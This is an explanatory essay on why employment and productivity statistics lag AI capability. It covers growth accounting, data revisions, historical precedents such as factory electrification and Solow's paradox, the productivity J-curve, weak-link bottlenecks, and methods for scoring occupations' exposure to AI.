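# Labor Market and Productivity Statistics as Lagging Signs of Transformative AI

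## What is measured, and what transformative AI would do to it

Labor market and productivity statistics are regular measures of how many people have jobs, what they are paid and how much they produce per hour. Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. A change of that size would have to show up in these statistics eventually, so economists and AI researchers watch them for signs that the change has begun.

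As of late 2026, labor market and productivity statistics show little sign of transformative AI. AI systems complete software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day, and they have proved famous theorems. Yet the US unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts output per hour in the third quarter 2.1 percent above its level a year before, about the average pace since 1947. Perhaps AI has not yet affected most of the work that employers pay for, or perhaps it has and the figures lag or measure the wrong things. To choose between these explanations, we first need to know what each figure measures.

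### Two definitions of transformative AI

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. Karnofsky conceded that this leaves a lot to judgment and added a more detailed version, which several kinds of AI could satisfy. The kind most relevant to labor statistics is AI that can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. But AI that did all the work of scientists in developing some epochal technology would also qualify, as would surveillance or autonomous weapons powerful enough to drive such a transition themselves, and either of these could happen while most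 people still had their jobs.

Karnofsky's wording has no condition on speed. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a research agenda by the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, adds the condition that the transition takes much less time than the earlier revolutions did. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Transformation Tracker*, a set of twelve regularly updated indicators, uses the same condition.

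The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is meant literally. Open Philanthropy found that most newcomers misread it, partly because it sounds like talk of a "4th industrial revolution". Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. That period includes electrification, cars and computers, so an AI boom on the scale of the computer boom would fall well short of the Industrial Revolution.

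The other common definition is quantitative. In Filan's (2021) interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, counts AI as transformative if it makes economic growth ten times faster. The world economy would then double every two and a half years instead of every 25, growing about 32 percent a year instead of about 2.8 percent. Davidson gives the threshold more loosely as 20 to 30 percent a year.

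Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, quotes Cotra's definition with a proviso: the tenfold acceleration assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. This matters a good deal for anyone reading statistics. With the proviso, transformative AI could already exist while growth stays ordinary, simply because firms have not got round to using it. (Kokotajlo goes further and argues that world GDP is a poor yardstick for AI timelines in any case.)

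### Signposts and indicators

A signpost is an observation chosen because it would be more likely if transformative AI were near than if it were not. Unemployment of 6 percent would be a weak signpost, since ordinary recessions also produce it. Economic growth of 30 percent a year would be nearly conclusive, but it would be nearly useless as a warning because the transition would already be under way.

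Economists also sort statistics by timing. A leading indicator moves before the change of interest, a coincident indicator moves with it, and a lagging indicator moves only after the change has begun. In an ordinary business cycle, building permits lead, payroll employment roughly coincides, and the average length of unemployment lags.

These labels make sense only relative to a particular event. Payroll employment coincides with recessions, but it lags AI capability, because employers can't give a job to an AI system until the system can do it. A fall in hiring could precede mass unemployment and still lag the AI that caused it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list candidate indicators for each stage, from computing power and energy use, through AI's performance on tests, to productivity, wages, jobs and the division of income. They treat share prices and interest rates as possible early signals,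 since investors act on what they expect. The Stanford tracker mostly covers the last stage, where the economic effects themselves should appear.

### Output per hour, and what is left over

Labor productivity is inflation-adjusted output divided by hours worked. If a bookkeeping firm's ten employees each work 40 hours a week and together produce $20,000 worth of services in that time, the firm's productivity is $20,000 divided by 400 hours, or $50 an hour. Now the firm buys an AI system. If the same employees produce $22,000 worth in the same hours at unchanged prices, productivity rises 10 percent, to $55 an hour. It also rises to $55 if the firm keeps producing $20,000 worth and cuts its hours to about 364. The productivity figure is the same in both cases, even though nobody lost work in the first and roughly one job in eleven was cut in the second.

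To measure productivity across the economy, the Bureau of Labor Statistics divides an index of output by an index of hours worked, so productivity growth is roughly output growth minus growth in hours. In the third quarter of 2026, output rose at an annual rate of 3.7 percent and hours at 0.1 percent, so productivity rose at a rate of 3.6 percent. An annual rate is what a quarter's change would amount to if it continued for a year; within the quarter, productivity rose about 0.9 percent. The headline series covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76 percent of GDP, and leaves out government and nonprofit institutions. If AI made public schools far more efficient, the gain would not appear in this series.

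Labor productivity can also rise because workers have more equipment. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is an attempt to strip that out. It is the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labor:

TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labor growth

In this formula, α is capital's share of income, which is used to measure how much an extra percent of capital adds to output. Suppose output grows by 3 percent, capital by 4 percent and hours by 0.5 percent, with α at 0.4. Capital contributes 1.6 points and labor 0.3, so TFP growth is 1.1 percent. Labor productivity grows by 2.5 percent, and the extra 1.4 points come from the increase in capital per hour worked. A rush to build data centers could therefore raise labor productivity without any growth in TFP. But TFP is a residual, so it includes any errors in measuring output, capital or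 hours.

### Jobs, and the flows that change them

The official US definition of employment is broad and includes anyone who did any paid work during the survey week, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Unemployed people had no job that week, were available for work and had actively looked for it in the past four weeks, though those expecting recall from a layoff need not have looked. The labor force is the employed plus the unemployed. The unemployment rate is the unemployed as a share of the labor force, and the participation rate is the labor force as a share of the civilian population aged 16 and over, excluding people in institutions.

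A worker who loses a job to AI and stops looking for another no longer counts as unemployed. In October 2026, about 7.1 million people were unemployed in a labor force of 170.7 million, a rate of 4.1 percent. If one million of them had stopped looking, the rate would have been 3.6 percent without anyone finding a job. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in November. Rainey reported that the unemployment rate fell by a tenth of a percentage point because the labor force shrank by about 178,000, while employers cut 6,000 jobs. The unemployment rate can also fail to reflect shorter hours, since someone whose employer cuts a full-time job to one day a week still counts as employed.

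Employment is a stock that changes by the number of hires minus the number of separations (quits, layoffs, retirements and other departures). If a firm of 100 people loses three a month through quits and retirements and stops replacing them, it will have 97 people after one month, even though it laid no one off. Vacancies are open positions that employers are trying to fill.

### Where the US figures come from, and how late they are

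| Source | What it covers | First figures | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey | Employment, unemployment and participation, by age and other groups | About three weeks after the survey week | New population estimates each January |
| Employer survey | Jobs, hours and pay, by industry | Same day as the household survey | Two monthly revisions, then a yearly benchmark |
| Job openings survey | Vacancies, hires and separations | About five weeks after the month ends | Monthly and yearly revisions |
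| Payroll-company records | Jobs and pay at the company's clients | Days to weeks | Depends on the company |
| Unemployment insurance tax records | Nearly all payroll jobs | Five to six months after the quarter ends | Corrections as employers' reports come in |
| Productivity release | Output per hour, labor costs and labor share | About five weeks after the quarter ends | A revision a month later, then yearly updates |

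The monthly household survey reaches about 60,000 households and includes the self-employed, but its employment figure has to move by about 650,000 in a month before the change is statistically significant. The monthly employer survey covers about 119,000 businesses and agencies, and its threshold is about 122,000. November's loss of 6,000 jobs is hard to tell apart from the gain of 90,000 that analysts had expected, because the gap between them is smaller than that threshold.

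The first published figures are also revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics initially put September 2026 job growth at 29,000, then raised it to 60,000, and a month later lowered it to 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Once a year, the Bureau corrects the level of employment using employers' unemployment insurance tax records. The October 2026 figures still relied on the count for March 2025. Between corrections, the Bureau uses a statistical model based on past patterns to estimate the net effect of firms opening and closing. If AI let new firms start with far fewer employees than they used to, that model could overstate employment until the Bureau corrected the figures against the tax records.

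Payroll companies such as ADP, which pay wages on behalf of other businesses, have records that are available quickly and are detailed enough to follow individual workers, but their clients are not a random sample of employers. None of these sources records whether AI did a piece of work, so researchers have to rely on outside data for that, usually a score for each occupation's exposure to AI.

Timing within the month adds to the delay. A layoff on October 20 came after the October survey period, so it could not appear until the November figures, published on December 4. Even the fastest official count therefore lagged the layoff by more than six weeks, in addition to the time employers take to put AI to use.

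### If AI could do all the work

*The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024) explains full substitution by looking at which input limits production. Before industrialization, land was scarce, and labor was cheap because the population could grow to as many people as the land could feed. Machines and better technology then made labor the scarce input, and living standards in advanced economies rose about twentyfold. AI and robots that could replace people in every kind of work would end that scarcity, because firms could build more of them like any other equipment.

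In the growth-accounting formula, this amounts to α rising toward 1. The labor term disappears, and output becomes A × capital, where A is the level of technology. If people invest a share s of output each year and a fraction δ of the capital wears out, both capital and output grow at the rate s × A − δ. With s at 25 percent and δ at 5 percent, growth is about 3 percent a year when a dollar of capital yields 33 cents of annual output, and 20 percent when it yields a full dollar. Growth keeps accelerating as long as technology keeps improving.

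Most of the productivity and income statistics would then move in a predictable direction. Labor productivity would rise sharply because output would grow while hours worked stayed flat or fell. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab expects TFP growth to rise as well, though growth accounting would attribute part of the boom to the larger number of machines. Capital's share of income would approach 100 percent and labor's share would approach zero. Real interest rates would rise, because capital would earn more and because people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save. The ratio of capital to output is less predictable. It might rise during the building phase and fall later as each machine produced more, so the Stanford tracker omits it.

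The effects on jobs and pay are less straightforward. Korinek describes simulations he made with Donghyun Suh in which transformative AI arrives within 5 or 20 years. Output grows more than tenfold over two decades, while total labor income first rises and then falls almost to nothing. For the 20-year case, *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) gives growth of about 18 percent a year and a fall in wages of about 85 percent. Rising pay early on would therefore not rule out a later collapse. Theory also does not settle how much of the collapse would come from lower pay and how much from lost jobs. If people accepted wages as low as the cost of a machine doing the same work, many could keep working for very little. If they refused, or if minimum wages ruled it out, employment, participation, vacancies and hires would fall. Separations would jump and then decline as fewer people had jobs to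 leave. Unemployment might rise at first and then fall as people stopped looking for work.

On July 1, 2026, the Stanford tracker rated output, TFP and labor productivity growth as neutral and the evidence from capital's share of income as strong. It found no decisive evidence of transformation overall. The strong rating deserves some caution because the test compares recent values with the level the trend had reached in 2010. A share that was already rising can score as strong evidence by continuing to rise, without any break that would point to AI.

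### If AI only assists

Suppose the bookkeeping firm keeps all its staff and AI makes each of them 10 percent more productive. The effect on employment depends on how much more bookkeeping customers want. If the firm passes the saving on in lower prices and customers buy 5 percent more, it needs about 5 percent fewer hours. If they buy 20 percent more, it needs about 9 percent more hours. Even in the first case, customers have money left over to spend elsewhere, and that spending supports jobs in other firms. Productivity can rise across an economy for a long time without lowering total employment, as long as people are still needed for some of the work.

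History mostly supports this possibility. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think it likely that machines have already taken over more than 80 percent of the tasks that people did in 1800, yet most adults still work, largely at tasks that hardly existed then. Under full substitution, people could no longer keep working by moving to new tasks, because the kind of AI Korinek has in mind could do those too.

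## Why economic statistics trail AI capability, and by how long

Whether AI replaces workers or assists them, the change will show up late in the statistics. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The best agent's work was at least as good as the human professional's on 2.5 percent of the projects. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The top score rose more than sixteenfold while US output per hour grew at about its ordinary pace.

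Before a capability measured by a test score can affect economic statistics, a company has to turn it into a product, and other firms have to adopt the product and then reorganize work around it. The reorganized work has to change output or staffing, and a statistical agency has to collect and publish the figures.

### The delay, step by step

A new AI capability can become a product immediately or take years. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the day it published the score. Waymo gave demonstration drives in self-driving cars in 2010 but needed about a decade and a half to remove the human safety monitor, as Infante recounts in *When will AI transform the economy*. The cars could drive early on, but they made too many mistakes to drive alone.

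Infante uses an imaginary translation firm to explain why reliability matters so much. The firm has three ways to translate a book of 5,000 sentences. It can pay a person $18,000, pay $6,000 to have someone check a machine translation plus $3.60 for each sentence that needs redoing, or publish the machine's version unchecked and lose $50 in future business for every wrong sentence. If the machine gets half the sentences right, checking and correcting costs $15,000, one sixth less than paying a person to translate the book. At 97 percent accuracy, it costs about $6,500 and still takes a person more than 100 hours. At 98 percent, publishing unchecked becomes the cheapest choice at $5,000, and the firm needs no translator.

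The dollar figures are invented, and Infante admits that the $50 is arbitrary. Still, for a lot of work, savings will probably stay modest for a long time before the need for people drops suddenly. At an accuracy of 41 percent, the firm would save only about 8 percent. Freelance projects differ from the sentences in this example, but it suggests how an impressive score on the Remote Labor Index could coincide with a small effect on costs.

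Adoption has been quick by historical standards. By the summer of 2026, roughly 44 months after the launch of ChatGPT, about 20 percent of US firms used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in *What is really happening to jobs*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. In a survey of households, more than 40 percent of employed people used AI at work. This figure is higher partly because large firms are more likely to adopt AI. Most of this use is shallow. Firms typically apply AI in one or two departments, or only now and then, and many are still running pilots.

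Reorganization is the step whose timing is hardest to estimate. Eighty percent of executives in a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey said that AI had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity. The history of the personal computer suggests an upper figure of ten years or more. SIEPR notes that firms invested heavily in PCs in the 1980s, but measurable returns appeared only in the late 1990s, after firms had also bought business software, retrained workers and reorganized.

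A firm that has reorganized can lay people off immediately. If it instead waits for people to leave, and loses 1 percent of its staff a month, it needs about ten months to shrink by a tenth.

Publication adds about two months for the monthly jobs figures and far longer for detailed industry accounts. In February 2026, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) looked for AI's effects using industry data that ended in 2023. Lack of access doesn't explain the gap, since both researchers work at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that compiles US GDP.

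| Step | Shortest (months) | Longest (months) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to product | 0 | 180 | Claude Fable 5.2; Waymo |
| Product to adoption | 12 | 44 | Assumption; ChatGPT's launch to use by a fifth of firms |
| Adoption to reorganized work | 12 | 120 | Assumption; personal computers |
| Reorganized work to fewer jobs | 0 | 10 | Immediate layoffs; not replacing people who leave |
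| Change to publication | 2 | 26 | Monthly jobs figures; industry accounts |

The two 12-month entries allow one annual budget cycle for buying the system and another for rebuilding work around it. Both entries are guesses, because the evidence so far gives no firm lower limit.

Suppose an AI system first proves able to do most routine bookkeeping in January 2027. On the shortest path, the delays total 26 months, so the drop in bookkeeping jobs appears in the figures of March 2029. For a long path, we can leave out Waymo's 180 months, because bookkeeping errors rarely endanger lives, and still use the monthly jobs figures. The delays then total 0 + 44 + 120 + 10 + 2 = 176 months, so the drop appears in September 2041. A researcher relying on the industry accounts would wait another two years in either case.

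Adding the delays together somewhat overstates the lag, because firms move at different speeds. The fastest will have cut jobs before the slowest have bought any AI, so the first traces could appear in the statistics well before the combined delay has passed. But even with a lag of 26 months, figures published in December 2026 would reflect the AI of October 2024, a full year before the best agent scored 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index.

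### Electric motors

The best-known precedent, the electrification of factories, was much slower. Factories began using electric motors around 1884. At the turn of the century, motors still supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical drive, according to a 1990 essay by the economic historian Paul David cited in Faster, Please's *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. Their share rose to just over 50 percent in 1919 and about 78 percent in 1929, which *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) puts at 45 years after the first factory use.

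Productivity growth was just as slow to pick up. For about three decades, TFP in US manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003).

Part of the delay came from the price of electricity, which fell substantially only after about 1914. A larger part came from the design of existing factories. Steam-powered factories ran their machines from rotating shafts and belts, and owners had little reason to scrap buildings that still worked. Many added motors to turn sections of the old shafting, an arrangement called group drive. The big gains came with unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so they could be light, single-story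 buildings with the machines placed in the order of the work. Materials moved through faster, and managers could alter one department without stopping the rest.

Electricity was not the only cause of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress then restricted it. Industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and tried harder to keep their workers. David and Wright argue that these labor market changes and the new factories reinforced each other.

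The long lag in factory electrification occurred mostly in the United States, which went first and had old factories to replace. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. In Japan, many small workshops had never had steam engines, and small motors let their owners go straight from hand tools to electric machines. By 1930 the switch was more complete in Japan than in the United States.

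### Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," an observation that became known as Solow's paradox. US productivity growth did pick up in the second half of the 1990s, and by about 2000 economists broadly agreed that information technology had contributed a good deal to it. Highfill and Samuels put the interval between the remark and the consensus at about 13 years.

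One explanation is that Solow looked too early. Office and computing machines provided 1.5 percent of the services that US businesses got from their equipment in 1979, compared with about 14 percent in 1990. David and Wright compare the level of computerization in the late 1980s with the level of factory electrification around 1900.

They also think firms used personal computers in ways that were unlikely to raise productivity much. Office workers got better-looking documents and more elaborate reports, but the organization of their work changed little. Many firms used PCs as terminals for their old mainframes, much as factory owners had attached motors to their old shafts.

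Computers were slow to show up in the productivity figures partly because statisticians were still learning how to count them. Until 1999, the Bureau of Economic Analysis did not count software that firms bought or wrote for themselves as investment. Other revisions in the 1990s took better account of falling computer prices and of shifts in what people bought.

Neither precedent gives a timetable for AI. David and Wright warn against predicting even the path of computers from their resemblance to motors. They think history can show that it is too soon to be disappointed in a technology, but not that a productivity surge must follow.

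### The productivity J-curve

Reorganization can also lower measured productivity before raising it. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) trace this to investments that the national accounts largely miss, such as new procedures, staff training and experience in managing a new technology. The statistics count the hours that firms devote to these investments but not what those hours produce. Later the investments raise ordinary output, which the statistics do count, though they still omit the capital that helped produce it. A graph of the resulting error dips and then rises, roughly like the letter J.

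Roughly, the accounting is:

measured TFP growth ≈ true TFP growth − growth from hidden investment + growth from hidden capital

Hidden investment has a minus sign because the statistics omit it from output. Hidden capital has a plus sign because they omit it from inputs, so its contribution is counted in the residual. Once both stop growing, the two terms are zero and the error in measured growth disappears.

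The bookkeeping firm from the previous section has ten employees, who produce $20,000 worth of services a week, or $50 per hour worked. Suppose the firm gets an AI system, whose price we ignore here, and two employees spend a year doing nothing but redesigning procedures and training their colleagues. Measured output falls to $16,000 a week, and measured productivity falls to $40 an hour. But the new procedures and training are also output, worth $4,000 a week at the firm's usual rate, or $208,000 over the year. If the statistics counted this output, measured productivity would still be $50 an hour.

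The next year all ten go back to bookkeeping and produce $22,000 worth a week, or $55 an hour. Because the staff and equipment are the same as at the start, conventional accounting attributes the entire 10 percent gain to TFP. Yet the firm now owns $208,000 worth of procedures and training. If such an asset has to earn 25 percent a year to cover interest and wear, then $52,000 a year, or $1,000 a week, is a return on the earlier investment. That is half of the extra $2,000. With the starting level set at 100, measured TFP falls to 80 and then rises to 110, while corrected TFP stays at 100 and then rises to 105.

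Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used stock market values to estimate hidden capital. If a dollar of computer equipment adds much more than a dollar to a firm's market value, they infer that investors are also valuing the training and procedures that came with it. With this correction, they calculated that US TFP was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. Most of the difference came from software. They found that the effect of AI was small but growing, though that was before ChatGPT.

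The method assumes that share prices are right. If investors are too optimistic about AI, their optimism will look like hidden capital. Using the J-curve to explain current figures is also risky, because it can be made to fit almost any of them. Weak productivity is consistent with the early part of the curve, but it is equally consistent with AI being no use. Independent evidence of the investment, such as records of hours spent on retraining and redesign, followed by the predicted rise in productivity, would support the J-curve explanation.

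### Weak links

Even firms that have finished reorganizing may get less out of AI than its abilities suggest. Suppose a set of accounts takes 40 hours to prepare, and AI does half the work instantly, leaving 20 hours. Output per hour at most doubles, however good the AI is at its half. If AI instantly does a share f of the work and the rest is unchanged, output per hour can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f), which is 10 when AI does 90 percent of the work and 100 when it does 99 percent.

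The economist Charles Jones calls the remaining tasks weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than those available in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put the idea into a formula for total output Y, which depends on the output Yᵢ of each task:

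Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below 1

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, tasks are poor substitutes for each other, so even if every task but one had infinite output, Y would only equal the output of the remaining task.

The limit of a doubling applies when each product needs its tasks in fixed proportions. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a similar formula that allows some flexibility in those proportions. With σ at one half, making half the tasks almost free would let output per hour rise fourfold. Output would double because twice as many people could work on each remaining task, and double again because firms could use the cheap tasks much more heavily. This gain would happen once and have no lasting effect on the growth rate, but even a doubling spread over ten years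 would mean about 7 percent growth a year, which would be clearly visible in the productivity figures.

The outcome depends mainly on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulated two futures. If automation continues at the pace seen across American business since 1950, growth speeds up only slightly, to 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links are gone. Both simulations depend on an estimate of how many tasks firms automated in the past. Jones and Tonetti got that estimate by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call heroic, and they describe the draft's numbers as preliminary.

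Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from another of Jones's essays, even though Jones expects AI's abilities to keep growing very rapidly. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will arrive sooner than Jones assumes. In the fastest of Jones's scenarios that the post discusses, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30 percent. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, provided automation advances fast enough. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take the bottlenecks.

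Weak links also make the lag uneven. In the accounting example, increasing AI's share of the work from zero to 50 percent raises the ceiling on productivity from 1 to 2, and the next 40 percentage points raise it to 10. The statistics could therefore change little for a long time while automation progresses steadily, then change quickly near the end.

### Whether organizations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast society changes will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on the speed of technical progress. In medicine, for example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They want researchers to ask how institutions could test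 drugs faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, argues that new AI methods, useful applications and adoption each proceed at their own speed, and that the economic effects will take decades. It counts electricity as a normal technology too, so the word "normal" is not meant to belittle AI.

AI may spread faster than electrification did because it requires less rebuilding. Factory owners had to put up new buildings to get the full benefit of electric motors, whereas AI is software that runs on computers offices already have and improves whenever the supplier updates it. About 16 years after factories began using electric motors, the motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power driving factory machinery. Generative AI reached more than 40 percent of workers in under four years. These figures measure different things,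 and occasional use of a chatbot is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory, but the difference in speed is large.

AI might also help firms install it, since it can write the code that connects it to a firm's records, draft the new procedures and train the staff. Such work makes up much of the hidden investment behind the J-curve. If AI did three quarters of the preparation at the bookkeeping firm, the rest would take half an employee instead of two, and measured productivity would dip to $47.50 an hour instead of $40. New firms could avoid much of the dip because they have no old procedures to replace, just as the Japanese workshops had no steam engines to replace. Infante guesses that the whole AI transition might take 15 years, but would not be shocked by 10 or 30, compared with about 60 for computers and 150 for the Industrial Revolution.

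The evidence favors the faster view on adoption, but so far it has favored Kapoor and colleagues on reorganization, because many executives report no effect. However, those executives answered before Claude Fable 5.2 came out, and they had used systems that needed much more help. If AI cut adoption and reorganization to three months each, the shortest path in the bookkeeping example would shrink from 26 months to eight, and the job losses would appear in September 2027 instead of March 2029. Clinical trials would still delay new drugs, even with faster adoption and reorganization.

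## Scoring occupations for exposure to AI

AI reaches some jobs much sooner than others, so national totals could easily hide its first effects. Researchers therefore compare occupations that AI should affect a lot with occupations it should barely affect. Ideally they would sort occupations by how much AI each one uses. But surveys that ask workers about this are often too small to give figures for detailed occupations, according to Yin and Ogut's *Who Uses AI?* (2026). Nearly every study instead uses an exposure score, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, or is already doing.

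Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, assign an exposure score to each worker's occupation in ADP's payroll records. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) extends that work by ranking more than 730 occupations by exposure and splitting them into fifths. Because the split is by number of occupations, each fifth's share of workers can differ widely. In November 2022 the most exposed fifth accounted for 38.3 percent of the workers in the sample, and the least exposed fifth accounted for 6.4 percent.

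The three best-known kinds of score all start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes roughly 1,000 occupations by the tasks people do and the abilities they need.

### Matching AI to human abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, adapt a score that they first built before ChatGPT existed. They took ten applications of AI, such as image recognition, translation and strategy games, and the 52 abilities in O*NET, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. About 2,000 online workers judged whether each application could be used for each ability, according to Steele and Cruz's *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). An ability's exposure, A, is the sum of its ten relatedness scores. An occupation's exposure is the average over its abilities, with more weight on those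 that matter more in the job:

exposure = Σ(A × L × I) / Σ(L × I)

Here L is how prevalent the ability is in the occupation and I is how important it is. Suppose a job uses only two abilities: reading, with an exposure of 6, and a steady hand, with an exposure of 1. If L × I is 12 for reading and 4 for the steady hand, the job scores 4.75. With the weights reversed, it scores 2.25. Felten and colleagues then rescale the results so that the average occupation scores zero. The score can rank occupations, but it doesn't give the share of anyone's work that AI could do.

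The 2023 version counted only language modeling and dropped the other nine AI applications. The new scores correlated at 0.979 with the old ones, but the top of the list changed. Telemarketers replaced genetic counselors in first place, and college English teachers came second. The score deliberately doesn't distinguish between AI that gives a telemarketer useful prompts during a call and AI that makes the call itself.

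### Rating tasks

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) scores occupations by the tasks people do at work instead of the abilities they need. It rates 19,265 tasks by whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could cut the time needed by at least half without lowering quality. A task gets 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score, called β, is the average over its tasks, with tasks that O*NET lists as core counting double. Tasks that need additional software count as 0 in a lower variant of the score, α, and as 1 in a higher one, ζ.

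The average occupation had a β of 0.30 when human raters applied the rubric and 0.34 when GPT-4 did. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) gives averages by occupational group, from 0.07 for construction to 0.74 for computing and mathematics.

An occupation can have a high β and still need much of its human labor. If a language model exactly halved the time each of a bookkeeper's tasks took, the bookkeeper would score 1, but the firm would still need half the hours. Eloundou and colleagues concede that the 50 percent threshold is somewhat arbitrary and that their raters knew language models better than they knew the occupations.

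### Counting what people use AI for

AI may be able to do tasks that people don't use it for. Eloundou and colleagues gave authorizing drug refills the full score of 1, but *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) reports no observed use of Claude for that task. Massenkoff and McCrory work at Anthropic, which publishes an index of how people use Claude. Software matches each conversation to the O*NET task it most resembles, and the simplest usage score is an occupation's share of all the conversations.

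Massenkoff and McCrory's own score, observed exposure, combines usage with feasibility. As Steele and Cruz describe it, a task gets 0 if Eloundou and colleagues rated it below 0.5, or if it accounts for less than 0.0025 percent of Claude traffic, which is about 100 queries. Any other task gets:

task score = 0.5 + 0.5 × automated share

The automated share is the fraction of a task's usage in which people hand the work over to Claude instead of working on it with Claude. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the time workers spend on each task.

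Computer programmers came out on top at 75 percent, and about 30 percent of workers were in occupations that scored zero, including cooks and lifeguards. For computing and mathematical jobs as a whole, Massenkoff and McCrory put feasible exposure at 94 percent and observed exposure at 33 percent. (The 94 percent is higher than the 0.74 above partly because they give more weight to time-consuming tasks and large occupations.)

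A task that barely passes the cutoff scores at least 0.5, even if people still do it by hand millions of times a week, so the 75 percent figure for programming does not mean that Claude does 75 percent of the work.

### One occupation, two scores

Suppose a bookkeeper has five tasks. The ratings and usage figures below are invented. Both methods use the same time weights, so their results differ only because they score the tasks differently.

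| Task | Share of time | Rating for β | Claude usage | Automated share | Observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record invoices and payments | 30% | 1 | Above cutoff | 80% | 0.9 |
| Reconcile bank statements | 25% | 0.5 | Below cutoff | – | 0 |
| Write to clients and suppliers | 20% | 1 | Above cutoff | 20% | 0.6 |
| Prepare monthly reports | 15% | 1 | Below cutoff | – | 0 |
| Take checks to the bank | 10% | 0 | None | – | 0 |
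| **Whole occupation** | 100% | **0.78** | | | **0.39** |

β is 0.30 + 0.125 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.775, and observed exposure is 0.27 + 0.12 = 0.39. A study based on β would probably put bookkeepers among the most exposed workers. So would a study based on observed exposure, even though the score is half as large, because the average occupation scores only 0.08 on that measure. The two kinds of score therefore need separate scales.

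The scores also depend on the task weights, and would be 0.70 and 0.30 if every task counted equally. Bouquet (2026) objects that occupational averages often combine jobs in which workers spend very different amounts of time on the same exposed tasks.

### Automation and augmentation

To find the automated share, Anthropic has Claude sort conversations into five patterns, two of which count as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it, as when a bookkeeper pastes in 40 invoices and asks for the ledger entries. In a feedback loop, Claude does the work with only small corrections from the user. The other three patterns count as augmentation: refining a piece of work together, asking Claude to explain something, and asking it to check work the user has already done. Claude can also mark a conversation as fitting none of the five.

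Steele and Cruz report that in August 2025 automation accounted for about 40 percent of queries in the chat application and about 70 percent of queries through the interface that firms use to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic later reported that augmentation accounted for just over half of chat conversations.

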